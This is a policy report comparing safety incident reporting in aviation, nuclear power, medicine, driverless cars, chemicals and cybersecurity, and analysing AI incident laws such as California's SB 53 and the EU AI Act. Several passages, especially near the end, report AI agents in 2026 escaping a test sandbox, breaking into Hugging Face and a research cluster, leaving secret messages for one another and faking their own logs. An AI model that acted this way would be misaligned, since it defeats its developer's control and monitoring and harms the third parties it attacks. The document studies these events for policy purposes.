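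The FAA had NASA run the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) because it expected pilots to distrust a program run by the agency that could suspend their licenses. *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, an article from the American pilots' association AOPA, quotes the FAA acknowledging this. The FAA also runs air traffic control, so a report may describe the FAA's own mistake. The FAA pays for ASRS but is not allowed to ask who filed a report, and it says that NASA has never breached a reporter's confidentiality. Pilots would need much more trust in a regulator that kept the reports itself and promised not to look at the names.

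### How the NTSB investigates

The NTSB investigates the causes of accidents and leaves courts to decide who is at fault. Under the regulation reproduced in FindLaw's *Nature of investigation*, its investigations have no opposing parties and do not determine anyone's rights, liability or blame. This leaves room for root-cause analysis, which examines the conditions that made an accident possible as well as its immediate trigger. A court deciding who should pay has less reason to ask how to fix those conditions. In the TWA case, the NTSB named the crew's early descent as the probable cause, but traced that decision to unclear air traffic procedures and listed the FAA's inaction and the poor chart as contributing factors.

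Companies whose staff or products were involved in an accident can join the National Transportation Safety Board's (NTSB) fact-finding. They supply engineers who know the equipment, but NTSB guidance excludes lawyers, insurers and anyone who represents claimants. Each participating company must agree, on an NTSB form, to withhold no relevant information, and a company that misbehaves can be removed from the investigation. The NTSB does its own analysis but depends heavily on experts employed by companies with a stake in the findings. If a company or witness refuses to provide evidence, the NTSB can issue a subpoena and ask a federal court to enforce it.

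Under the U.S. Code, no part of an NTSB report on an accident can be used as evidence in a civil suit for damages arising from it. This gives companies and witnesses less reason to fight over the wording of the findings. But the regulations, in eCFR's *Definitions*, distinguish the Board's report from its investigators' factual reports, which courts may admit. A judge can also let the parties hear a cockpit recording under seal if they need it for a fair trial. Victims' families can therefore sue using the facts, but they have to prove fault without the NTSB's conclusions. The bar applies only to civil suits for damages, so it does not rule out a criminal case.

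The NTSB cannot order safety improvements. When it makes a recommendation to the Secretary of Transportation, whose department includes the FAA, the secretary must reply in writing within 90 days, say whether the department will adopt all of it, part of it or none, and give reasons for any refusal. The NTSB publishes the status of each recommendation, including whether it considers the response acceptable, so the public can see when an agency ignores one. The NTSB made 14 recommendations after the TWA crash. The FAA changed the rules on approach clearances and required airlines to install a device that warns crews when they are about to fly into the ground.

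### What the system missed on the 737 MAX

Reporting channels work badly when a manufacturer conceals how its product behaves. Boeing equipped the 737 MAX with software called MCAS, which pushed the plane's nose down when a sensor indicated that it was too high. During development, Boeing made the software more powerful and extended it to low-speed flight. In a 2021 agreement with federal prosecutors, the company admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived FAA officials about MCAS. Those officials were responsible for pilot training, and because of the deception, manuals and training materials for U.S. airlines didn't mention the software. A jury acquitted one of the two pilots in 2022.

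A near miss also came before the first crash. On October 28, 2018, a faulty sensor set off MCAS on a Lion Air plane in Indonesia. The crew regained control with help from a third pilot who happened to be in the cockpit. They logged the disagreements between instruments, but not how they had regained control. The plane crashed the next morning with a different crew, killing all 189 people on board.

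The pilots could not have fully reported the near miss through any channel, because they did not know that MCAS existed. Boeing did know, and in 2017 its engineers also found that a warning about disagreeing sensors didn't work on most MAX planes. Boeing decided that this did not affect safety and told neither the FAA nor the airlines until after the crash. Manufacturers have to report certain failures and defects to the FAA, but such a duty is weak if the manufacturer's own first judgment determines what it reports.

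After the crash, pilots quickly learned about MCAS from the investigation, and one American captain complained to ASRS that the flight manual was inadequate. The FAA estimated that without a fix, the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. It ordered airlines to update their instructions to pilots but let the plane keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. The second crash, in Ethiopia in March 2019, killed 157 people. Much of what Boeing had known came out later, through prosecutors, Congress and the stockholders' suit against its directors.

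Congress responded in 2020 by requiring manufacturers to tell the FAA, before it certifies an airliner, about systems that move the flight controls without a pilot's command. AI developers may need a similar duty to disclose risks before anything goes wrong, because a developer that uses its own system internally is both manufacturer and operator, and is usually the only one who sees an accident happen.

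### How much safety reporting has bought

Flying has become far safer since 1974, but nobody can say how much of the improvement came from reporting. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened to the whole country at once, so researchers have no comparable group of airlines that went without it. Engines, simulators, navigation and weather forecasting also improved over the same years. NASA credits ASRS with a part in several reforms, including the 1981 rule against nonessential conversation in the cockpit during critical parts of a flight. In 2026 it described the number of accidents prevented as "unknowable", which is closer to the truth than its 1996 claim that ASRS had "without any doubt" saved lives.

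The effect of the ground warning device is better documented. The FAA says the device helped cut crashes into terrain from one in every three million flights to fewer than one in 20 million. Reporting contributed to this drop, because the FAA required the device after the NTSB investigated Flight 514, but the benefit came from installing the equipment. This evidence supports mandatory notice and investigation more than it supports voluntary reports.

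In January 2025, an Army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington's National Airport, killing 67 people. The NTSB then counted 15,214 occasions between October 2021 and December 2024 when a helicopter and an airliner had come within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other. The FAA could have found this pattern and acted on it before the collision. It had far more data than in 1974, when it did not act on explicit warnings, but it still missed the danger.

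Annual accident figures do little to show how much reporting has improved aviation safety. *Aviation Safety's Toughest Challenge* (Broderick) reports from industry data that the worldwide accident rate for airliners fell in 2025 while the fatal accident rate rose, with eight fatal accidents. With numbers this small, one or two crashes can reverse the trend. The most reasonable conclusion is that reporting helped aviation choose which problems to fix and contributed to making flying safer, though the size of that contribution can't be measured.

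### Conditions that AI lacks

Airlines fly a small number of aircraft types, and their crews use the same airports and similar charts, so United's lesson would have applied unchanged at TWA. AI developers train different models and change them often, so a report about one model's behavior may be of little use to a competitor, or even to the same developer a few months later. Reports about the equipment around the models should apply more widely. For example, a warning about the open connection in Irregular's tests would have been useful to every client.

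The FAA's offer of protection is valuable to pilots because they have licenses to lose. AI engineers don't, and are more likely to fear dismissal or a lawsuit, so an AI version of ASRS would have to offer a different kind of protection. Pilots also tend to notice a near miss quickly because they are on board and their own lives are at risk, while AI agents run unattended, often thousands at a time. Part 830 can require immediate notice because a missing airliner is noticed quickly, but an AI developer may not discover a break-in for months.

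The law also requires airliners to carry flight recorders, which survive most crashes and let investigators check what the crew and the airline tell them. One recorder on Flight 514 traced its altitude, and another captured the captain saying "Eighteen hundred is the bottom". AI transcripts can provide more evidence than flight recorders because they can include the model's written reasoning. Researchers can also rerun an episode with one detail changed, as Anthropic did, which crash investigators cannot do with the original crew. But aviation rules specify what a recorder must capture, and an accident investigator can take custody of it. An AI developer largely decides for itself what to log, how long to keep it and who may read it.

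A duty to preserve records doesn't help if the records are already gone. When a panel blew off a 737 MAX in January 2024, the cockpit voice recorder, which kept only the latest two hours of sound, recorded over the accident before anyone stopped it. Congress has since required 25-hour recorders. AI companies would need to keep records for much longer than that. Anthropic was able to find its January break-in months later only because it still had the transcripts.

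## Reporting in nuclear power, medicine, chemicals, road vehicles and cybersecurity

Aviation has the best-known reporting system, but other industries resemble AI more closely in some ways. A hospital can harm a patient without noticing, much as an AI developer can miss a break-in by its own agents. A company testing driverless cars holds most of the evidence about a crash. Regulators in each industry have had to decide which events a company must report, how quickly, to whom, and how much of the report the public may see.

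The table lists the main federal rules. The nuclear rows follow the eCFR's *Immediate notification requirements for operating nuclear power reactors* (current to July 2026) and *Licensee event report system*. The cybersecurity row describes a proposed rule that was not yet in force in November 2026.

| Industry and rule | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
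| Nuclear power, first notice (10 CFR 50.72) | A declared emergency, a forced shutdown, unplanned use of a safety system, or a serious loss of protection | 1 hour for an emergency; 1, 4 or 8 hours for other events | Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) | Most notices, on the NRC's website |
| Nuclear power, written report (10 CFR 50.73) | Events on a similar list | 60 days after discovery | NRC | Most reports |
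| Medical devices, manufacturers (21 CFR Part 803) | A death, a serious injury, or a malfunction likely to cause either if it happened again | 30 days after the manufacturer becomes aware; 5 working days in urgent cases | Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | An online database, without patients' names or trade secrets |
| Medical devices, hospitals and nursing homes (21 CFR Part 803) | A death or serious injury that a device may have caused | 10 working days | The manufacturer, and also the FDA for deaths | Reports that reach the FDA, in the same database |
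| Automated driving (federal general order, 2025 version) | A crash with the system on in the last 30 seconds that causes, for example, a death, a hospital visit or an airbag deployment | 5 days; monthly for lesser crashes of self-driving cars | National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) | Crash data, though companies can ask to withhold their account of events |
| Chemicals (40 CFR Part 1604) | An accidental release that causes a death, a hospital admission or at least $1 million in damage | 8 hours | Chemical Safety Board (CSB) | A list of reported accidents |
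| Cybersecurity (CIRCIA, proposed) | A substantial cyber incident, or a ransom payment | 72 hours after the victim reasonably believes an incident occurred; 24 hours after a payment | Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) | Anonymized summaries |

### Nuclear power before and after Three Mile Island

On September 24, 1977, a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, a nuclear plant in Ohio. The valve should have let some pressure out of the cooling system and then closed, but water kept escaping through it. Because of a misleading gauge reading, the operators thought the system held too much water and cut back the emergency pumps that were refilling it. Fortunately, the reactor was running at only 9% of full power. After about 20 minutes, the operators realized what had happened and closed a backup valve before the fuel overheated.

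Babcock & Wilcox had designed both that reactor and the ones at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. In February 1978 one of its engineers, Bert Dunn, warned in a memo that the same mistake at higher power could be very serious. He called for new instructions to operators, but the company sent none. On March 28, 1979, a relief valve stuck open at Three Mile Island while the reactor was at 97% power. The operators cut back the same pumps and took more than two hours to close the backup valve. About half the core melted in the worst accident in American commercial nuclear power.

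Davis-Besse's owner had reported the 1977 event to the NRC. President Carter's commission on the accident found that the NRC collected much information about operating plants but had no systematic way to search it for problems that several plants might share. One company's lesson did not reach another that needed it, just as United Airlines' warning never reached TWA.

Urgent notification also failed at Three Mile Island. The accident began at 4 a.m., and the plant declared an emergency shortly before 7. Its call to the NRC's regional office reached an answering service, and the NRC learned of the accident only when the office opened at 7:45. The NRC's 1980 rule, *Immediate Reporting of Significant Events at Operating Nuclear Power Reactors*, fixed this with a dedicated telephone line to an operations center where an officer is always on duty.

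Under the current version, a plant must call within an hour of declaring an emergency. It has four hours to report the automatic shutdown of a running reactor, unless the shutdown was part of a planned test. It has eight hours to report a condition that could have kept equipment from doing an essential job such as cooling the core.

Several features of this rule would suit AI. Plants must report automatic shutdowns even though these usually mean that a safeguard worked, so Google's reason for keeping quiet about Gemini would not have counted under a similar rule. The rule covers events that a plant discovers up to three years late, so an AI version would include the January break-in that Anthropic found in August. After its first call, a plant must immediately pass on any information about "plant behavior that is not understood", so it can't wait until it has an explanation, as OpenAI did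 before writing to Australia.

Plants must also report any "unanalyzed condition" (roughly, a situation that the plant's safety studies did not consider) that significantly degrades safety, so the regulator does not have to foresee every kind of failure. Ortega (2025), in *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats*, suggests a similar rule for AI. A developer would write out its argument that a model does not threaten national security, then have 24 hours to report any event that weakened a claim in the argument. The proposal covers only models that the public can use, so it would have missed most of the 2026 accidents, but a developer could write the same kind of argument for its internal tests.

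The utilities founded their own organization, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), in December 1979 because they thought an accident at one plant could turn the public against all of them. INPO collects reports of equipment failures and mistakes, works out what other plants could learn from them, and tells every operator. Its teams also visit and grade each plant. The grades affect what the plant pays for insurance, and chief executives see how their plants compare with others.

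INPO keeps its reports confidential, and in 1992 a federal appeals court let the NRC withhold copies that INPO had given it voluntarily. In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim (2025) compare reporting in nine American industries and find that few systems pursue both learning and accountability. They suggest that the two goals may need separate systems, because a company that expects a fine will say less. The nuclear industry has roughly this arrangement, with INPO mainly for learning and the NRC for enforcement.

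American reactors averaged around seven unplanned automatic shutdowns a year each in 1980 and less than one by the late 1990s. INPO probably deserves some of the credit, but it is unclear how much, because the NRC also tightened its rules and utilities retrained their operators in those years.

Neither body prevented the next serious problem at Davis-Besse. In March 2002, workers found that leaking boric acid had eaten a hole about the size of a football into the reactor's steel lid, leaving only a thin lining to hold back the cooling water. The owner had persuaded the NRC to let it postpone an inspection. In 2006 the company agreed to pay $28 million and accepted that its employees had given the NRC false information.

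The NRC rated the hole at level 3 on the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES), which runs from 0, for an event with no safety significance, to 7, for a major accident. Levels 1 to 3 are incidents and levels 4 to 7 are accidents, and each step is roughly a tenfold increase in severity. Three Mile Island is a 5, while Chernobyl and Fukushima are both 7s. The hole at Davis-Besse released nothing, but ratings also depend on how much protection an event removed, so a near miss can get a fairly high rating. On a scale for AI that measured only harm, the visa applications and most of the break-ins would get very low ratings.

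The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES) helps governments explain an event to the public, but it is a poor trigger for a report because the rating can take weeks to settle. Japan first rated the Fukushima accident at 4, then raised it to 5 after a week and to 7 after a month. American plants instead report the events listed in the regulation, before those events are rated.

That list has been getting shorter. NRC's *Reporting Requirements for Nuclear Power Reactors and Independent Spent Fuel Storage Installations* (2000) cut back reports of events with "little or no safety significance". NRC staff's *Reporting Requirements for Nonemergency Events at Nuclear Power Plants* (2024) proposed eliminating more of the triggers for reporting events short of an emergency. The NRC took up the subject again in September 2026 as part of a much larger proposed overhaul, which would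 also reduce routine recordkeeping (*Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed*, gHale, 2026). The final rule is due on March 31, 2027, according to Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026), so the first nuclear row of the table may soon be out of date.

Analysts who receive fewer routine reports can spend more time on the important ones, but it is hard to know in advance which reports will be important. In 1977, a valve that stuck open for 20 minutes at 9% power, with no damage, must have looked like a minor event.

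### Medicine and the harm that hospitals miss

The best measurements of underreporting come from American hospitals. The inspector general of the US health department took a sample of hospital patients on Medicare, the public insurance program for older and disabled people. Reviewers read the patients' medical records to identify those harmed by their care, and the office then checked which of these cases the hospitals had recorded in their own systems.

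A study published in 2012 found that hospitals' reporting systems had captured only 14% of the harm to patients. The newest study, published in July 2025, found that about a quarter of patients who left the hospital in October 2018 had suffered some harm, and that hospitals had captured half of it. Hospitals may have improved, but the difference is only a rough guide to how much, because the two studies used different samples and may have counted harm differently.

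Staff often did not report an injury because they did not regard it as harm, for example when they saw it as an expected side effect of treatment, or because their hospital did not usually record events of that kind. Concealment does not seem to explain most of the missing half. OpenAI's staff also failed to recognize an incident in July 2026, when they repaired a crashed service without realizing what had caused the crash. A penalty for hiding incidents does little to make people report incidents they don't recognize. They need a list of specific events to report, and someone has to check the records independently, as the inspector general did.

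According to the 2025 study, hospitals investigated few of the harmful events they recorded, and even fewer of these events led to changes that would make patients safer. A hospital could therefore meet a reporting target while continuing to harm patients in the same ways.

Some industries do much better. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that the FAA receives reports of 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft. One reason is that, although most reports arrive through one central system, at least 10 others contribute. Air traffic staff supply 7% of the reports and add details to another 7% filed by others. Wei and Heim also describe a study of an emergency department in which staff identified most of the new incidents, but patients, families and the hospital's risk managers identified others.

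Having more people and firms report accidents would help less with AI, because the people affected often notice nothing. The most useful firms to add would be those that help run AI tests. For example, a rule could have required Irregular to tell a government agency about the fault in its tests when it told its clients.

Medical devices have had a reporting rule since 1984. It initially covered manufacturers but not hospitals, and in 1986 Congress's auditors found that hospitals had told the FDA about less than 1% of the device problems they encountered. Congress extended the duty to hospitals in 1990. Under the current rule, manufacturers must report near misses, meaning malfunctions that hurt nobody but would be likely to cause death or serious injury if they happened again.

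For about 20 years, though, the FDA kept millions of these reports out of its public database. It let some manufacturers send periodic summaries of problems it considered well understood, so that its reviewers did not have to read thousands of nearly identical forms. The summaries were a reasonable way to handle the volume, but they went into a separate internal database that most doctors did not know existed.

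The effect was worst for surgical staplers, which cut and seal tissue and can cause severe bleeding or infection if they misfire. Kaiser Health News reported in March 2019 that the public database contained 84 reports of stapler injuries or malfunctions for 2016, while the hidden one contained nearly 10,000 malfunctions. A surgeon who checked the public database would have seen less than 1% of the reports. Within months the FDA ended the program and published the old data, which covered more than 5 million events since 1999. It later regulated staplers for internal use more strictly.

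Manufacturers can still report many malfunctions in summary form, but the FDA now publishes the summaries. AI companies will probably need a similar arrangement, because software can repeat one mistake thousands of times. A single summary of 19 similar visa applications would be easier to use than 19 separate reports, as long as it stated the number of applications and outsiders could read it.

### Road vehicles and the incomplete account at Cruise

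NHTSA, the US road safety agency, has required companies by order to report crashes involving automated driving since June 2021. The order covers self-driving cars and driver-assistance systems such as Tesla's Autopilot, which steer and brake while a human supervises. A crash counts if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. Companies therefore can't omit a crash on the grounds that the software handed control back to the driver a moment earlier or was not at fault.

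In October 2023, Cruise, General Motors' self-driving car company, filed a crash report that was on time but misleading. A human driver in San Francisco had hit a pedestrian and thrown her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet, injuring her further.

Cruise's first reports to NHTSA mentioned the collision but not the dragging. The company also met officials and played them a video. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm Cruise hired to investigate, reported that staff meant to let the video "speak for itself", but a poor internet connection interrupted it in some meetings and nobody explained what it showed. More than 100 employees already knew about the dragging. California's Department of Motor Vehicles said it learned of the dragging from another government agency.

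The department suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks after the crash. The financial penalties came later:

| Authority | Date | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| California Public Utilities Commission | Mid-2024 | $112,500 |
| NHTSA | September 2024 | $1.5 million |
| US Justice Department | November 2024 | $500,000 |

In the Justice Department's case, Cruise admitted that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation. The three penalties add up to about $2.1 million. General Motors had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise before it stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, so the fines alone would hardly have mattered. Losing the permits mattered more because Cruise could not carry passengers without them. AI developers don't need a permit to train a model or to test one on their own computers, so no regulator can stop that work by revoking one.

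Reporting worked in one respect, because NHTSA and the state both had a report to compare with the video. A regulator with only the company's written account would have had no reason to doubt it. For an AI accident, regulators would have to compare the company's report with the transcripts instead.

NHTSA loosened its order in April 2025, effective that June. Companies now have five days to report a serious crash instead of one. A driver-assistance crash no longer counts merely because a vehicle needed towing, and minor crashes of self-driving cars count only if the damage probably exceeds $1,000. The administration presented the changes as removing unnecessary paperwork. A five-day report may be more accurate than a one-day report, though Cruise's problem was not a lack of time. The changes also make it hard to compare crash numbers from before and after June 2025, because the later numbers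 exclude crashes that would previously have counted.

Crash counts are easy to misread even when the reporting rules stay the same. When NHTSA published its first data, in June 2022, Tesla accounted for 273 of the 392 crashes involving driver-assistance systems, and Honda was second with 90. But Tesla had roughly 830,000 cars with these systems on American roads. Its cars also send crash data to the company automatically, while other manufacturers often rely on customer complaints to learn of crashes. Tesla's high count is therefore weak evidence that its system was more dangerous.

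A fair comparison of companies' crash counts requires the number of miles each company's cars have driven. Suppose one company's cars have 60 crashes in 20 million miles, and another's have 6 crashes in 1 million miles. The first company has ten times as many crashes but half the crash rate. NHTSA's order does not require companies to report total mileage. Waymo, which runs the largest American robotaxi service, publishes its mileage, and its researchers have used the figures to argue that its cars crash less often than human drivers. Outsiders can't do the same calculation for a company that doesn't publish its mileage. A fair comparison also has to account for where the cars drive, since a mile on an empty highway carries less risk than one in central San Francisco.

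The AI accidents of 2026 have the same problem. When Anthropic announced its first three break-ins, it said how many test runs it had searched, so others can estimate a rate, at least for break-ins that a search can find. If a developer reports one break-in without saying how many runs it searched, readers can't tell whether its models are safer or it searched very little.

### Chemicals, cybersecurity and rules that arrive late

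Congress created the Chemical Safety Board in 1990 to investigate chemical accidents, much as the NTSB investigates plane crashes. Congress also told the board to write a rule requiring companies to report accidental releases. The board opened in 1998 but had no such rule for the next two decades. It asked for public comments on a possible rule in 2009 but did not finish it. In the meantime, the board learned of accidents from news reports and from calls that companies had to make to other agencies.

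Environmental and community groups sued in 2017. In February 2019, a federal judge ruled that the delay was unreasonable and gave the board 12 months to issue the rule. The board issued the short rule in February 2020, about a year after the court set the deadline and more than 29 years after Congress asked for it.

Without the rule, the board could still investigate major explosions, since these make the news, but it had no dependable record of smaller ones. Nobody can now work out whether the smaller ones became more or less common between 1998 and 2020. AI accidents have no dependable record either, and later researchers will have no baseline for the years that pass without a reporting rule.

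The federal rule on cyberattacks is less overdue, but it has missed every deadline so far. Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) in March 2022, the year after an attack on Colonial Pipeline cut fuel supplies along the East Coast. Colonial had told the FBI about the attack, but the acting director of CISA, the agency that warns other companies, told senators that Colonial had not contacted CISA directly.

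The act left the details to CISA, and companies have no duty to report under it until CISA's rule takes effect. CISA was originally due to propose a rule by March 2024 and issue a final one 18 months after that, according to *CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity on Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. CISA published its proposal in April 2024. Hunton's *CISA Plans to Finalize Cyber Incident Reporting Regulations in September 2026* (2026) reports that CISA then missed the legal deadline of October 2025 and its own target of May 2026, and had to postpone public meetings on the rule when the Department of Homeland Security's funding lapsed. More than 1,200 people took part when CISA held the meetings in June.

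CISA also missed its next target, September 2026, and sent the final rule to the White House for review on October 1. The review was still under way on November 11, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026), and most reporting to CISA remained voluntary. The rule is expected to take effect in early 2027, nearly five years after the act, according to National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026).

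Much of the delay comes from disagreement about scope. According to Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer* (2026), the proposal would cover about 316,000 organizations in 16 sectors. Critics quoted in the fuller version of the Wiley alert, reproduced in Mondaq's *CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity On Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements* (2026), warned that the definition of an incident would flood CISA with unimportant reports. They also objected that companies would have to report the same attack to several agencies and that the reports would collect sensitive information about victims.

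The companies making these complaints would bear the cost of reporting, but the NRC did have the problem they describe before Three Mile Island, when it received more reports than it could use. CISA has made some preparations. In November it added standard terms for attackers' methods to its voluntary form, which should make it easier to spot the same attack in reports from different companies. The proposal would also exempt a company that has already reported to another federal agency, if that agency has agreed to share the information with CISA.

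The rule should be stronger than the voluntary system. CISA will be able to issue subpoenas, and the government can enforce them through the courts, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *US: Critical Infrastructure Braces for New Cyber Reporting Rules* (2026). The proposal would also require a company to keep its records of a reported incident for two years.

CIRCIA would still have been of limited use in the AI accidents of 2026, because it requires the victim to report. Hugging Face might have had to report the July breach, if it was large enough to be covered, but could not have identified whose agent was responsible. OpenAI could have identified the agent as its own, but would have had no duty to report that its agents had attacked someone else. It might have had to report that they had taken over one of its own research clusters, if a company's own agents count as intruders.

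The deadline is also hard to apply to victims who are unaware of an incident. The 72 hours start when a company reasonably believes that an incident has occurred, and the two organizations that Anthropic reached in July did not know of one until Anthropic told them.

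## AI incident reporting laws in US states and the European Union

AI incident reporting laws require the developer to report, whereas CIRCIA will require the victim of a cyberattack to do so. The developer is better placed to recognize an agent as its own. California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, was the first American law of this kind. New York and Illinois followed with similar laws, and the EU AI Act contains two reporting duties.

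The Hugging Face breach tested these laws within months. California officials concluded that OpenAI had no duty to report it, while OpenAI notified authorities in the EU. The outcomes differed mainly because the laws define a reportable event differently.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act, as amended) | EU AI Act, Article 55 | EU AI Act, Article 73 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations | Developers of the largest models, defined mainly by computing power | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 operations | Providers of high-risk AI systems |
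| Trigger | A critical safety incident | A critical safety incident, defined much as in California | A serious incident | A serious incident |
| Deadline | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours from determining that an incident occurred | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code of Practice | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for the most disruptive events |
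| Content | Date, why the event qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use | Date, why the event qualifies and a short description | Relevant information and possible corrective measures; the Code adds detail | A first report, which may be incomplete, then a full one |
| Recipient | Governor's Office of Emergency Services | DIGIT, a new state office | The European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | The national market surveillance authority |
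| What the public sees | An anonymized annual summary, from 2027 | An annual report by the state | Nothing routinely | Nothing routinely |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation, for large developers only | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Set by each member state |
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | August 2, 2025, with fines from August 2, 2026 | With the high-risk rules, from December 2027 or August 2028 |

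CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) describes Illinois' law, SB 315, and New York's law as similar to California's.

### What SB 53 requires

The reporting duty applies to every developer that has trained a frontier model or started to train one. The full text, which appears in a database of AI laws as AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), includes later fine-tuning when it counts the computing power used. But the penalties apply only to large developers, defined as those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. A well-funded laboratory with nothing to sell would have to report an incident but could not be fined under the act for failing to do so.

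Much of the law depends on its definition of a catastrophic risk, which is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which the model does at least one of three things: gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carries out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or evades the control of its developer or user. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage.

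SB 53 then lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

| Event | Operative words | Harm needed |
|---|---|---|
| Someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behavior), alters them or removes them without permission | "results in death or bodily injury" | Death or injury |
| A catastrophic risk comes true | "Harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk" | Harm, apparently on a catastrophic scale |
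| The developer loses control of a model | "causing death or bodily injury" | Death or injury |
| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring | "in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk" | None, but the event must show increased risk |

Only the fourth category can cover a near miss. The first and third require at least one person to be hurt, and the second requires harm from a catastrophic risk, which most naturally means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage.

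The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis written two days before the legislature adjourned for the year, reports that amendments had narrowed some of the bill's categories to events that actually cause harm, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and dropped a requirement for independent audits. The sponsors made these changes to address opponents' concerns, so the high threshold was a deliberate compromise.

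A developer normally has 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to report it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, which could be the police.

The 24-hour rule applies only to an event that is already a critical safety incident. Suppose an escaped agent starts shutting down a hospital's computers, and the developer's staff notice before any patient is hurt. The developer has lost control of the model, but the third category also requires an injury. Unless the agent had also deceived the developer in the way the fourth category describes, SB 53 might not require the developer to warn anyone until a patient was harmed, though most developers would presumably call the hospital anyway.

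Developers file reports through an online portal run by the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). Members of the public can use it too, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. Hugging Face could therefore have filed a report, and so could Irregular, which has no duty to report because it tests models and does not train them. The office must review developers' reports but may choose whether to review the public's.

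### Internal-use summaries and the annual report

Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose, large developers must also send the office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. This is one of the few provisions in American law aimed at internal use.

But a summary of a risk assessment, unlike an incident report, covers what the developer thinks could happen, and the law doesn't require it to list actual incidents. OpenAI could have sent an accurate summary at the end of June 2026 that left out the agents' first escape onto the internet in May, if the people writing it didn't know about the escape or didn't connect it with a catastrophe.

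SB 53 separately requires large developers to publish a safety framework that covers internal use, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight. OpenAI therefore had to describe how it would manage a danger similar to the one that arose in July, but it had to report the July event to the state only if the event met one of the law's four definitions of a reportable incident.

California exempts the incident reports and internal-use summaries that developers file from its public records law, and the office must let only staff who need the summaries see them. The office and the attorney general may share incident reports with the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies after considering the risks to trade secrets and security.

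Starting on January 1, 2027, the office must send the legislature and the governor an annual report with anonymized and combined information about the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. Anonymizing will be difficult because so few companies train models this large that a date and a one-sentence description could identify the company. The first report could also contain no incidents. An empty report would still be useful because, after the many accidents of 2026, it would show how few of them the law covers.

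The office can also let developers comply through a federal standard if that standard is at least as strict as California's. A developer that chooses this route violates SB 53 if it fails to follow the federal standard. Even a voluntary federal guidance document can qualify, so California could in principle make one binding on companies that opt in, though few would opt in to a standard stricter than California's.

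### Why California did not require a report on the breach

On August 10, 2026, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a state hearing that the Hugging Face breach "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. A spokesperson later said that SB 53 is not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. Neither statement discussed each of the law's four categories, but the text supports the office's conclusion on three of them.

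The agents' access to Hugging Face's servers and to one of OpenAI's research clusters did not injure anyone. That rules out the first category, whether or not they touched model weights, and the third, even though OpenAI had lost control of the agents.

The incident falls outside the second category only because it did too little harm. The agents carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and evaded OpenAI's control, which are two of the three kinds of behavior in the definition of catastrophic risk. But they obtained a limited amount of data and some credentials, and nobody has suggested damage near $1 billion.

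The fourth category comes much closer to applying. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, investigated the breach for OpenAI. According to Mission Local, METR found that agents left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their own activity logs. Faking logs looks like a deceptive technique for defeating the developer's monitoring. Whether the category applies then depends on two further conditions.

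One condition is that the behavior must occur outside "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reads this as excluding the kind of test OpenAI was running, but that reading is too broad. The exclusion appears only in the fourth category, where "this behavior" most naturally refers to deceiving the developer to subvert its controls. OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking, with the usual safety filters switched off, and had not asked the agents to falsify their logs or leave the test environment. On this narrower reading, the exclusion would not apply.

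The deception must also demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk. OpenAI could argue that the agents were only trying to get the answers to a test and came nowhere near killing 50 people. The state could reply that a much worse attack is more likely when hundreds of agents can attack another company while hiding evidence from their operator. SB 53 does not specify how large an increase must be to count as material or how to measure it.

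The office's conclusion is therefore reasonable but not certain. Snow also stated it 16 days before METR and OpenAI published their reports, when much less was known about what the agents had hidden. If a developer discovers new facts like these, an event it had correctly left unreported could become reportable. On the reading most favorable to reporting, OpenAI's 15 days to report would have started when it discovered the deception.

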